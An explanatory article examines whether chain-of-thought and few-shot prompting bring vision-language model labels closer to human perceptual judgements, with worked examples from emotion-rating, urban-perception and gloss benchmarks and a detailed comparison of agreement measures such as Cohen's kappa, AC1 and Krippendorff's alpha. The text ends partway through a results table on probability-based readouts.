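# Whether Chain-of-Thought and Few-Shot Prompting Improve Agreement with Human Judgements on Perceptual Classification, and Why the Effect Varies by Model

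## Perceptual labels, human annotators and the three ways of prompting

Perceptual classification means labelling an image by how it looks to people, with human judgements as the standard. The label might say which emotion a face expresses, whether a street looks welcoming, or which of two surfaces is glossier. Researchers and planners who once needed people to answer such questions can now use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. The text given with the image is the prompt. Evaluators commonly try to improve on a plain question by adding a few labelled examples, or by telling the model to reason step by step before it answers. Both methods come from work on text. The evidence that they bring a model's labels closer to human ones is mixed, and the same change can raise agreement for one model and lower it for another.

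*Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits. Four psychology experts rated each portrait for 40 emotions, from 0 (absent) to 7 (maximal). Because the portraits don't show real people, the ratings record only the emotions that observers perceive. The experts often disagree. On one portrait, one expert rated Relief at 7, another at 3, and the other two at 0.

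Twelve Montreal residents from seven community organisations described 100 street scenes along 30 dimensions for *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (Mushkani, 2026). One dimension, Overall Impression, offered labels such as "Inviting", "Comfortable" and "Safe and secure", and also "Cannot judge". In *AppCon-Bench*, Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026) showed people and 12 VLMs pairs of rendered objects and asked which looked glossier.

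### Labels with an answer and labels without one

Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues also asked, about the same pairs, whether the two objects were made of the same material. That question has a physical answer, which the researchers knew because they had rendered the images. The gloss question has no physical answer because it asks how glossy the surfaces look, which depends on the lighting and the object's shape as well as the material. When only the lighting changed, people reported a difference in gloss between physically identical materials 62.8% of the time, and these reports were not errors.

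A more accurate model does not necessarily agree better with people, even when the question has a physically correct answer. The human participants in *AppCon-Bench* answered the same-material question correctly 63.3% of the time, so a model that made no mistakes would match them on only 63.3% of pairs. Qwen3.8-27B was right on 68.3% of pairs and Qwen3-VL-8B on 63.1%, but Qwen3-VL-8B agreed better with people. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.205, compared with 0.171 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of the reason may be that Qwen3.8-27B leaned towards "same". When the material properties differed and the model had reported differences in both gloss and metallicness, it still answered "same material" in 39.5% of cases, compared with 14% for people. The two measures do not always conflict (Gemma-4-31B had the highest accuracy and the highest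 kappa on this question), but a prompt that raises accuracy may leave agreement unchanged or lower it.

Some datasets include both labels based on rendering settings and human ratings. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes a gloss dataset with 9,998 rendered surfaces labelled high or low gloss, and another 50 surfaces that 20 human observers rated. Anyone who used the larger set to choose a prompt would be fitting the prompt to the rendering settings, and would still need the 50 rated surfaces to measure its agreement with human judgements.

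The Montreal form also mixes factual items, such as whether benches are present, with appraisals, such as whether the place is inviting, though people recorded both. Most of the seven VLMs that Mushkani ran came closer to the human consensus on visible attributes than on appraisals. An earlier report on the same benchmark, *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025), lists two exceptions, qwen2.5-vl, which did slightly worse on the factual items, and llama-4-maverick, which showed hardly any difference. Several models also chose "Not applicable" for Overall Impression more often than people did. The prompt had told them to use that label whenever the evidence was unclear, so some of the mismatch probably comes from the prompt rather than from how the models interpret the scenes.

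### How a VLM gets from an image to a label

The usual design has three parts. In Qwen3-VL (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), a vision encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. A small network called the merger compresses each two-by-two block of these vectors into one visual token. A language model takes in the visual tokens together with the words of the prompt. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) notes that in Qwen2.5-VL, the preceding generation, the image vectors enter the language model's context just as word vectors do.

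From there the language model writes text one token at a time. If *x* stands for everything in the prompt, image included, the probability of an output *y* made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

A rule called the readout then turns the output into a label, for example by searching the text for the word "welcoming". Prompts matter because, as the formula shows, the probability of the label depends on whatever comes before it, which can include worked examples or several sentences that the model has just written.

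### One photograph under three prompts

As a running example, suppose a city office has 300 street photographs and wants each labelled "welcoming" or "unwelcoming". Three annotators, working separately, have labelled all 300, and the office wants a prompt that makes a VLM agree with them about as well as they agree with one another.

One photograph in the set shows a side street of brick terraced houses in late afternoon, with two large trees, an empty bench and a corner shop with its shutter down. Two annotators called it welcoming and one called it unwelcoming.

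A direct prompt has no worked examples and asks for the label at once. Most papers call it "zero-shot".

> *(photograph of the side street)*
>
> Judge how this street would look to a person walking along it. Answer with one word, "welcoming" or "unwelcoming". Do not explain your answer.

A few-shot prompt puts a small number of labelled examples before the image to be judged.

> Judge how each street would look to a person walking along it. Answer with one word, "welcoming" or "unwelcoming". Do not explain your answer.
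>
> *(photograph of a shopping street with café tables)* Label: welcoming
>
> *(photograph of a road between blank warehouse walls)* Label: unwelcoming
>
> *(photograph of an underpass with a broken lamp)* Label: unwelcoming
>
> *(photograph of a small square with a fountain)* Label: welcoming
>
> *(photograph of the side street)* Label:

A chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt asks for reasoning before the label. The chain of thought is the text of that reasoning.

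> *(photograph of the side street)*
>
> Judge how this street would look to a person walking along it. Think step by step about what in the photograph would shape that person's impression. Then finish with a line that reads "Label: welcoming" or "Label: unwelcoming".

Under the CoT prompt, a model might write that the trees give shade, the houses are in good repair and the bench gives people a place to stop, and end with "welcoming". It might also start with the closed shutter and the absence of people in the same photograph, and end with the opposite label. In both cases, the label follows a paragraph of text that the model does not write under the direct prompt.

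Examples and reasoning are separate parts of a prompt, though the names in the literature blur this. The CoT prompt above contains no examples, which *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) calls "zero-shot CoT". Few-shot examples can carry labels alone, as above, or they can also include reasoning ("The café tables are full and the pavement is wide, so the street looks welcoming"), which makes the prompt few-shot CoT. With perceptual labels, an annotator who ticked "welcoming" gave no reasons, so whoever writes a few-shot CoT prompt has to supply them.

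A direct prompt includes an instruction not to explain because merely omitting the request for reasoning does not reliably produce a direct answer. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared "Think step by step" with an order to answer without explanation, and also with no instruction at all. Given no instruction, many models still wrote a short piece of reasoning.

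### Thinking mode

Many recent models also have a thinking mode, in which the model reasons before answering because developers have trained it to do so. Users can sometimes switch this mode off. Thinking mode is a setting, whereas CoT in the sense above depends on how the prompt is worded. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains how the switch works in the Qwen3 language models. When thinking is on, the model writes its reasoning in a marked block before the response. When thinking is off, the software inserts an empty block, and the model has learned to respond directly after it. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), thinking is also a flag that the user sets with each request, while the Qwen Team released Qwen3-VL in separate thinking and non-thinking variants.

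Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Think Once*, call a VLM "hybrid" when it uses the same weights to think before answering and to answer directly. Thinking can lower a hybrid model's score. On a visual mathematics benchmark, a version of Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored lower when thinking than when answering directly, while a version with 4 billion scored higher.

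The thinking setting and the wording of the prompt can vary independently. In one condition of *Thinking Inertia* (2026), thinking is switched off but the prompt includes "Think step by step", which brings the reasoning back as part of the ordinary answer. The reverse case is easier to miss. If the city office sends its direct prompt to a model with thinking on, the one-word reply follows reasoning that the office may never look at. Comparing the direct prompt with the CoT prompt would then mean comparing two kinds of reasoning.

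### Where the expectation of improvement came from

The case for including reasoning in prompts began with text tasks. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a worked solution to each example in ordinary few-shot prompts. They tested this on arithmetic problems, commonsense questions and symbolic puzzles such as joining the last letters of two names. In the best-known result, eight examples with reasoning raised the share of problems that PaLM 540B, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, solved on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, from 18% to 57%. Both prompts were few-shot, so the gain came from the added reasoning rather than from having examples.

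Wei and colleagues also ran two controls to test why chain-of-thought prompting worked. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before the answer, which gave it extra computation but no content. In the other, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as the plain few-shot prompt, which suggests that the written steps help because the model can use them when it writes the answer.

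In the same paper, chain-of-thought prompting helped only models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than without it. On arithmetic problems that take a single step, the change was very small or negative. Even the largest model gained little on CSQA, a set of commonsense questions.

Kojima and colleagues then showed that the examples were unnecessary. They added "Let's think step by step" to the question and compared all four combinations of examples and reasoning on OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Accuracy on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, was as follows.

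| | Answer only | Reasoning, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| Eight examples | 33.8% | 93.0% |

Reasoning raised accuracy far more here than examples did, and two examples without reasoning did almost as well (33.7%) as eight. On the commonsense benchmark CommonsenseQA (CSQA), however, zero-shot CoT lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, a commonsense benchmark whose questions need several pieces of background knowledge, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8% with zero-shot CoT, but most of that gain was an artefact of the phrase used to draw out the final answer. When Kojima and colleagues changed only that phrase, the score without reasoning rose to 54.3%, and CoT scored slightly lower with the same new phrase.

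By 2024 CoT had become the default way to get a language model to reason. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) checked whether it helps on nearly any reasoning problem, as they thought many readers of the literature expected. From all 4,642 papers at three 2024 conferences, they kept the 110 that compared CoT with direct answering, which gave 1,218 comparisons. CoT added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, the average was 56.8 with CoT and 56.1 without. Sprague and colleagues do not count this difference in CoT's favour, because CoT also uses more computation.

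They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and found much the same. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, while commonsense, language-understanding and reading-comprehension datasets showed little or no difference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that spans many subjects, up to 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. They also tested planning and execution separately on mathematics and logic problems, and found that CoT helped mainly with execution, where a model has to keep track of intermediate results.

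Chain-of-thought prompting helps newer models less, even on hard questions. Meincke and colleagues asked eight models 198 PhD-level science questions, 25 times each per condition. "Think step by step" raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's average score by 13.5% compared with telling it to answer directly, and GPT-4o-mini's by a statistically insignificant 4.4%. Among models with built-in reasoning, o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%.

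Almost all of these experiments scored answers against a key, so they measured accuracy rather than agreement with a group of annotators. They also used text rather than images. Sprague and colleagues count a problem as symbolic when a natural and widely accepted formal system can express it, as algebra can express a word problem. No such system exists for judging whether the side street looks welcoming, and the judgement has no intermediate results to track. If the pattern from text carried over to images, CoT would help little with classifying the 300 photographs, but that is a guess by analogy and needs to be tested on images.

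## Measuring agreement with people

The city office needs a measure of agreement to find out which prompt brings a model closest to its annotators. Several measures are in common use, and they can rank the same two prompts in opposite orders. Before calculating any of them, the office has to decide whose labels to collect, how many people should judge each photograph, and what the model should match.

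### Whose labels, and how many

The choice of annotators matters because groups of people can see the same street differently. Quintana, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities*, asked 1,000 people in five countries to compare street images for ten qualities. "Safe" produced the most differences between demographic groups within a country, though no demographic groups differed significantly in Santiago or Singapore. The researchers also scored the images with a model trained on Place Pulse 2.0, a much larger set of comparisons by people from 162 countries. The model's median scores were higher than the participants' by 15% for "safe" and 70% for "beautiful". Model error may explain some of that gap, but the gap is still a reason not to use labels from a worldwide crowd to measure how residents see their streets.

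A majority vote among three annotators per photograph is unreliable when people disagree about a street. If 60% of all residents would call a street welcoming, a majority of three residents picked at random will still call it "unwelcoming" 35% of the time.

The number of annotators needed depends on the purpose. To test whether a model can stand in for a human annotator, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask for at least three people and 50 to 100 items. Reliable comparisons between models can require far more annotators. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item for one dataset rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis accounted for each rater's habits across items. The office can use its three annotators to check whether the model labels about as well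 as one of them, but not to estimate what share of residents would call a given street welcoming.

### One person, the majority or the spread of answers

Suppose 70% of residents would call a street welcoming. A model that always answers "welcoming" matches the majority every time and a randomly chosen resident 70% of the time. A model that answers "welcoming" on 70% of runs and "unwelcoming" on 30% reproduces the distribution of opinion exactly, but it matches the majority only 70% of the time and a random resident only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The prompt that does best on one measure of agreement can therefore do worse on another.

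Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, say the choice depends on what the labels are for. Training or evaluating a model usually requires one label per item, so the signal that annotators share is what matters. Other researchers study the disagreement itself. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that much of the variation is genuine, because people disagree or several answers are plausible, and that treating it as noise assumes a ground truth that may not exist. The office can reasonably use the majority label to list streets to improve, but it needs the distribution of labels, and more annotators, to find out which streets divide opinion.

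The answer format also affects the human labels that the model is compared with. An annotator may find both labels reasonable for the side street with the closed shutter and still have to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this forced choice. If people tend to tick "welcoming" in such cases and the model tends to write "unwelcoming", the recorded labels differ even though neither answer was meant to rule out the other. The alternative is to let raters mark every label they find reasonable. The later version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, reports experiments on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. Models selected using forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those selected using the fuller answers.

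Annotators need a "cannot judge" option, separate from marking both labels, for photographs that do not support any answer, such as one in which a lorry hides most of the street. Without that option, their guesses go into the data as ordinary labels.

### Cohen's kappa, and a case where it changes the winner

Suppose the office uses the majority label, by which 60 of the 300 streets are unwelcoming. Under prompt A, the model flags 10 of those 60 and wrongly flags 5 others. Under prompt B, it flags 45 of the 60 and wrongly flags 45 others. Prompt A has the higher accuracy, with 245 photographs classified correctly compared with 240 for prompt B.

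Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of photographs on which the two sets of labels match. The expected share, *p*ₑ, is what two raters would reach if each used the labels as often as they actually did but assigned them at random. Under prompt A, people say "unwelcoming" 20% of the time and the model 5%, so

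$$p_e = 0.20 \times 0.05 + 0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.77, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.817 - 0.77}{1 - 0.77} = 0.20.$$

Under prompt B, the model labels 30% of streets "unwelcoming", which lowers expected agreement to 0.62 and raises kappa to 0.47. The table also includes a model that labels every street "welcoming", and another measure, Gwet's AC1.

| | Unwelcoming streets found | Wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Expected agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
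|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "welcoming" | 0 of 60 | 0 | 80.0% | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Prompt A | 10 of 60 | 5 | 81.7% | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Prompt B | 45 of 60 | 45 | 80.0% | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

Prompt A ranks first on accuracy, but with it the model labels only five more photographs correctly than a model that ignores the images. Prompt B has a much higher kappa because the model's labels under that prompt depend much more on which streets people find unwelcoming.

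AC1 reverses the order again. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes AC1 as more stable than kappa when one label is much more common than the other. That stability comes from a different estimate of chance agreement, which for two labels is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average rate at which the two raters use one of them. Here the estimate is so low that a model that never flags a street scores 0.76, higher than prompt B. An evaluator who switched from kappa to AC1 because the labels were unbalanced would pick the prompt that misses 50 of the 60 unwelcoming streets.

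Kappa isn't enough to choose between the prompts either, because the choice depends on how the office will use the labels. People also found two-thirds of the streets flagged under prompt A unwelcoming, compared with half of those flagged under prompt B. If the office sends an inspector to every flagged street and can make only 15 visits, prompt A may be more useful. Prompt B is better for labelling the whole set. The office should decide how it will use the labels before it sees the scores.

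### Low kappa with high raw agreement

Two raters can give the same label to most items and still have a low kappa. When one label dominates, the agreement expected by chance is high, so a few mismatches can eliminate most of the possible agreement beyond chance. *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2020) gives an example with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.375. If both raters had used two labels equally often, 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

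Kappa can fall below zero even when raters agree on most items. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two sets of ratings for the form of legal summaries matched exactly on 78.6% of items and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. Fourteen items could produce these figures if both raters gave the top score to 11 of them, one rater marked down one of the remaining three by one point, and the other rater marked down the other two by one point. Their 78.6% agreement would be below the 80.6% expected by chance, so kappa would be negative.

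With so few low scores, kappa depends mostly on where a handful of them happened to fall. It doesn't show that the raters see the items in opposite ways, nor does the 78.6% prove that they can recognise a poor summary. Adding items likely to get the rarer label helps, as does reporting agreement for each label separately. Kappa's sensitivity to rare labels also makes it hard to compare across datasets with different label balances. Two prompts tested on the same photographs are easier to compare because both are scored against the same human labels.

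### Scales, missing labels and several labels at once

Plain kappa counts every mismatch equally, which wastes information when the labels have an order. If annotators rate streets from 0 to 7 for how welcoming they look, a 6 against a 7 is a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 7. Weighted kappa takes this into account:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = (i-j)^2.$$

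The *o*ᵢⱼ are the observed shares of images that got rating *i* from one rater and *j* from the other, and the *e*ᵢⱼ are the shares expected by chance. With these quadratic weights, a seven-point disagreement counts 49 times as much as a one-point disagreement. The weights make sense only for ordered ratings, not for labels such as "Inviting", "Comfortable" and "Diverse".

Cohen's kappa also needs two raters who have labelled the same images. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters and missing labels, so it fits a dataset in which different people judged different images. It is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ the disagreement expected by chance. The evaluator chooses how to count disagreement, such as 0 or 1 for unordered labels or the squared difference for ratings. Alpha and kappa can differ even when two raters have labelled everything with unordered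 labels, although James calls them equivalent in that case. Kappa estimates chance agreement from each rater's own label frequencies, while alpha pools them, so alpha is lower when a model uses a label much more or less often than people do. For prompt A, which makes the model flag too few streets, alpha is 0.16 and kappa is 0.20. For prompt B, both are 0.47.

Some questions, such as which plants are visible, allow several labels at once. Jaccard overlap divides the number of labels that two sets share by the number that appear in either. If people ticked "Trees present" and "Grass present" and the model ticked "Trees present" and "Bushes present", the overlap is one third. The measure gives credit for partly correct answers, but it doesn't correct for chance. In a leafy city, a model that ticks "Trees present" for every image, regardless of what it shows, will still get a fair amount of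 overlap.

### Human–human agreement as a reference

James notes that the usual labels for ranges of kappa, from "poor" to "almost perfect", have no universally accepted thresholds. How well people agree with one another on the same images is a better guide to whether a kappa of 0.47 is good. Many researchers have gone further and treated human–human agreement as a ceiling, reasoning that a model can't agree with people better than they agree among themselves.

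A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other. If 70% of residents call a street welcoming, two random residents agree about it 58% of the time, while a model that always says "welcoming" agrees with a random resident 70% of the time. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) demonstrated the same effect by simulation. Two simulated annotators labelled items at random, with a probability that depended on one property of the item, and a simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels. Over 100 runs, the annotators agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.16, and the model agreed with them at about 0.35. The model did better because it always gave the more likely label, while each annotator sometimes didn't. This advantage depends on the model having access to what the annotators respond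 to. When their labels also depended on a property hidden from the model, it could agree with them less than they agreed with each other.

An average of several annotators is a stricter reference because individual quirks partly cancel out. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, examined a dataset in which 13 people had rated the similarity of 353 pairs of words. The reliability of a single person's ratings was 0.59, and that of the 13-person average was 0.95. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability *r*ₖ of an average of *k* raters from that of one rater, *r*₁:

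$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}.$$

With *r*₁ at 0.59, the average of three raters would have a reliability of 0.81. The formula applies to averages of numerical ratings. Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent for majority votes on two labels, so the office can't use it for "welcoming" and "unwelcoming". These reliabilities describe how well one average would agree with another. Averaging helps less when the comparison is with a single person, because that person's ratings are still noisy. Hallmen and colleagues found a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.468 between two experts, and 0.563 between the mean of three experts and the fourth.

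The reference must also be calculated in the same way as the model's score. Prompt B's 0.47 measures agreement with the majority, so the office shouldn't compare it with the average kappa between pairs of annotators. On the 70% street, a model that behaved exactly like one more resident would match another resident 58% of the time but the majority of three residents 61% of the time, so it would appear to do better than people when it had only done as well. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sets out two matched comparisons for numerical scores. One compares the model's agreement with individual raters against the agreement between pairs of raters. The other sets one rater aside and checks whether the model matches the pooled label as closely as that rater matches the median score of the others. By this standard, GPT-4-turbo scored significantly below people on every criterion for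 judging summaries of computer code, both across all items and on those where people agreed most.

Calderon and colleagues turn the held-out comparison into a test. They remove one annotator and check, for each item, whether the model or that annotator better matches the rest. Two annotators labelled the side street "welcoming" and one "unwelcoming". When the dissenter is removed, a model that labels it "welcoming" wins the comparison because it matches both remaining annotators and the dissenter matches neither. When one of the other two is removed, the remaining pair disagree, so either label matches one of them and the comparison is a tie. The test repeats this for every image and annotator. The model passes if, with an allowance for its lower cost, it does significantly better than at least half of the annotators.

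This requires the same people to label the whole set. Omar and colleagues avoid that requirement by replacing one human label per item with the model's and measuring how much agreement within the panel falls. Their default allows disagreement to rise by 10%, so for a panel of the size they used to set that default, alpha could drop from 0.50 to 0.45. They recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there may be too little agreement for a model to preserve.

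### Agreement in the Montreal benchmark

Mushkani's Montreal benchmark reports human agreement alongside the model scores. Participants completed 230 forms for 100 scenes, half photographs and half photorealistic synthetic images. The VLMs answered the same questions under a single direct prompt, so the results can't show what examples or reasoning would add, but they do show how much a score depends on how the evaluator constructs it.

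The models' overall scores ranged from 0.16 for llama-4-maverick to 0.31 for claude-sonnet. Each score averages accuracy on single-choice questions and Jaccard overlap on the rest, so a score of 0.31 is not comparable to a kappa of 0.31. The human consensus used for scoring is also limited, because each image had only one to three annotators. If an image had one annotator, that person's answers became the consensus. If it had two and they disagreed on a single-choice question, the image was left out of the accuracy calculation. On questions with several labels, the consensus included every label that at least half of the annotators ticked, so with two annotators it included any label that either of them ticked.

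Models scored higher on dimensions where people agreed more with one another. This pattern would appear even if models and people found different judgements hard. A model that always gave the most popular answer would match a random annotator 95% of the time on a question where 95% of people give that answer, and 60% of the time where only 60% do. Noisy labels also lower both agreement among people and the model's agreement with them. In Richie and colleagues' simulation, these two kinds of agreement correlated at 0.48, although every run used the same task and the same kind of model.

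The gap between model–human and human–human agreement on each dimension would be more informative, provided that both use the same measure. In the 2026 sequel, however, Mushkani gives models credit for partial overlap on questions with several labels but counts two annotators as agreeing only if their label sets are identical. Dimensions that depart from the general pattern still offer some clues. People agreed well about Economic Activities but models scored only moderately, so the images probably contain evidence that the models missed or the prompt did not elicit. Models scored high on Spatial Configuration although people agreed only moderately. Mushkani suggests that models may rely on strong expectations about layout where people hesitate between "open" and "semi-enclosed".

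The advantage on visible properties also needs careful interpretation. Average scores were near zero for Sustainability, Public Amenities and Cultural Elements, even though a camera can record recycling bins, water fountains and monuments. The label lists may partly explain this. None of these three dimensions has a label for absence, so anyone who saw no recycling bins had to choose "Not applicable", and agreement on that label didn't count as a match. Seating and Vegetation, on which most models did well, offered "No seating" and "No vegetation", and agreement on those labels did count. Accessibility Features also had a label for absence but still scored low, so the lists can't explain everything.

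### "Not applicable" and "Cannot judge"

For Overall Impression, the form let annotators decline by choosing "Cannot judge" or "Not applicable", and the 2026 paper reports that they distinguished between the two. A person who couldn't tell would therefore tick "Cannot judge". The prompt also listed both options, but a model that followed its instructions would write "Not applicable" in the same situation.

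The 2025 paper interpreted the models' frequent use of "Not applicable" as a conservative strategy and a sign that models and people had different expectations. The sequel links it to the wording of the prompt, which is a sounder explanation. People and models were using different codes for the same answer, so the difference in how often they chose "Not applicable" comes from a fault in the measurement and isn't evidence that models are more cautious.

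The fault also affects the scores. The sequel leaves out images on which the annotators' consensus was to decline. But if people chose "Comfortable" and an unsure model followed the prompt and wrote "Not applicable", its answer still counted as wrong, whereas a guess would sometimes have been right. A new prompt could therefore raise agreement just by making models decline less often, and an evaluator might credit the gain to the examples or reasoning in the prompt.

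To avoid this, people and models need the same options with the same definitions. An evaluator can then report how often each declines to label an image, whether they decline on the same images, and how well they agree on the images both labelled.

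## How the question's format and the reading of the answer change agreement

Replacing one prompt with another usually changes more than the prompting strategy. For example, the model may respond to the city office's CoT prompt by calling the trees welcoming before concluding that the street is not. A script that records the first "welcoming" it finds would store the wrong label, and one that doesn't match whole words would also find "welcoming" inside "unwelcoming". If agreement then changes, the office can't tell how much of the change comes from the reasoning and how much from the script.

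### A prompt that changed five things at once

Hallmen and colleagues studied portraits from a benchmark that Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) released in *EmoNet-Face*, with results for several commercial VLMs. *EmoNet-Face* used a "zero-shot" and a "multi-shot" prompt, found no clear pattern in favour of either, and concluded that VLMs on average did not dependably improve on random guessing. Hallmen and colleagues re-examined the two prompts and found that they differ in much more than the examples.

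| | Zero-shot prompt | Multi-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | None | Included |
| What the model rates | 40 emotions | 40 emotions and four other dimensions, such as arousal |
| Number of ratings | Exactly 25 | No fixed number |
| Emotions rated 0 | Must be left out | May be included |
| Reasons for each rating | Not requested | Requested |

The experts marked about eight emotions per portrait as present. A model that detects three has to invent ratings for 22 more to comply with the zero-shot prompt, and the scoring compares these ratings with the experts' zeros.

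Hallmen and colleagues re-scored the published replies on the five emotions that the experts rated most reliably, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.30: Elation, Amusement, Anger, Astonishment/Surprise and Thankfulness/Gratitude. Fear fell short of that threshold by 0.002. All the kappas are quadratic-weighted and compare a model with individual experts.

| System | Prompt | Emotions named per portrait | Kappa |
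|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Zero-shot | 25.0 | −0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Multi-shot | 4.9 | 0.432 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Zero-shot | 19.5 | 0.527 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Multi-shot | 4.2 | 0.385 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Multi-shot | 4.7 | 0.000 |
| One expert against another | – | 8.1 | 0.468 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash went from chance to nearly human agreement with the multi-shot prompt, but the worked examples may not be the reason. The prompt also removed the requirement for 25 emotions and added a request for reasons, and any of these changes could have produced the gain. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse with the same examples. It had not followed the 25-emotion requirement before (its count varied widely from portrait to portrait), so it had less to gain from the requirement's removal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had the examples and stayed at chance.

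Isolating the effect of the examples would require adding them to the zero-shot prompt and changing nothing else. Neither team ran that condition on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only the two Gemini Flash models have usable results under both the zero-shot and multi-shot prompts, and between the two prompts agreement rose for one model and fell for the other. GPT-4o refused the multi-shot prompt, three more models answered it with text that the parser couldn't read, and Claude returned empty replies to the zero-shot prompt.

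The demand for 25 emotions may not fully explain the low agreement either. Invented ratings add noise, but a broad smile should still get a higher rating for Elation than a scowl. Hume Face, a commercial expression-recognition system, gave nonzero scores to 31 emotions on every portrait and still reached 0.463. Gemini 2.5 Flash's kappa of −0.001 means its ratings had almost no relation to the faces, so either the invented ratings were as high as the genuine ones or something else went wrong in that run.

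### From a probability to a rating

Hallmen and colleagues then ran eleven open-weight VLMs, which anyone can download, with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters. They kept the same portraits, expert ratings and metric, but changed how they asked for the answer and how they read it.

Instead of requesting a written list, they asked a separate question for each of the 40 emotions, in the form "Does this face express Elation?" They began the model's reply with the word "Answer:", so that the next token should be "yes" or "no". The model never had to write that token. The researchers took the probabilities that it assigned to the possible next tokens and computed

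$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}},$$

where each *p* adds up the variants of a word, such as "Yes" and "yes".

A written list can lose information that the model's probabilities retain. For example, the four experts rated one portrait's Elation at 0, 1, 4 and 4. Gemma-4-12B-it listed ten emotions for it but left out Elation, so the scoring counted Elation as 0. The same model's P(yes) for Elation was only 0.011, but this was higher than on 84% of the portraits.

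Kappa needs ratings from 0 to 7, and a method called quantile mapping turns the probabilities into such ratings by rank. For a prediction *p* about emotion *c*, the rating is

$$r = Q_c(F_c(p)).$$

*F* gives the share of portraits for which the model predicted *p* or lower, and *Q* gives the rating at that same position when all the experts' ratings are sorted from lowest to highest. For example, if the experts gave an emotion 0 in 80% of their ratings, 1 in the next 6% and higher values in the rest, a portrait at the 84th percentile of the model's predictions would get a 1. If a model gives many portraits the same value, the method spreads them over the rating levels that the tied group covers.

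The mapping uses human ratings, so fitting it on the same portraits used for scoring could give a model an unfair advantage. The researchers therefore fitted it on one half of the portraits, applied it to the other half, swapped the halves, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. They did the same for ratings from written lists.

The eleven models averaged 0.425 when their answers were read from written lists, below the 0.468 agreement between two experts, even though each model was scored with the better of two list prompts. When the answers were read from P(yes), the models averaged 0.553 and all eleven scored above 0.468. The stricter three-expert reference was 0.563, and the models averaged 0.543 when scored on the same terms. Only GLM-4.6V-Flash was significantly above that reference, while six models were significantly below it. The smaller version of the model that Schuhmann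 and colleagues trained specifically for this task scored 0.555. Three of the general-purpose VLMs scored significantly higher than that without any training on the portraits.

The readout also changed how the models ranked, including which came first. InternVL3.5-8B rose from seventh to second, and Ministral-3-14B fell from fourth to eighth. The wording of the yes/no question mattered less, since every model's agreement stayed above 0.468 under each of three phrasings.

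### What produced the gain

Unlike the old procedure, the new one asks about one emotion at a time and reads a probability. To separate the effects of these two changes, Hallmen and colleagues asked for a single digit from 0 to 7 for each emotion on 500 portraits. Agreement between two experts on this subset was 0.454.

| What the model is asked for | What the evaluator reads | Mean kappa |
|---|---|---|
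| One list of ratings | The written ratings | about 0.41 |
| A digit for each emotion | The written digit | 0.472 |
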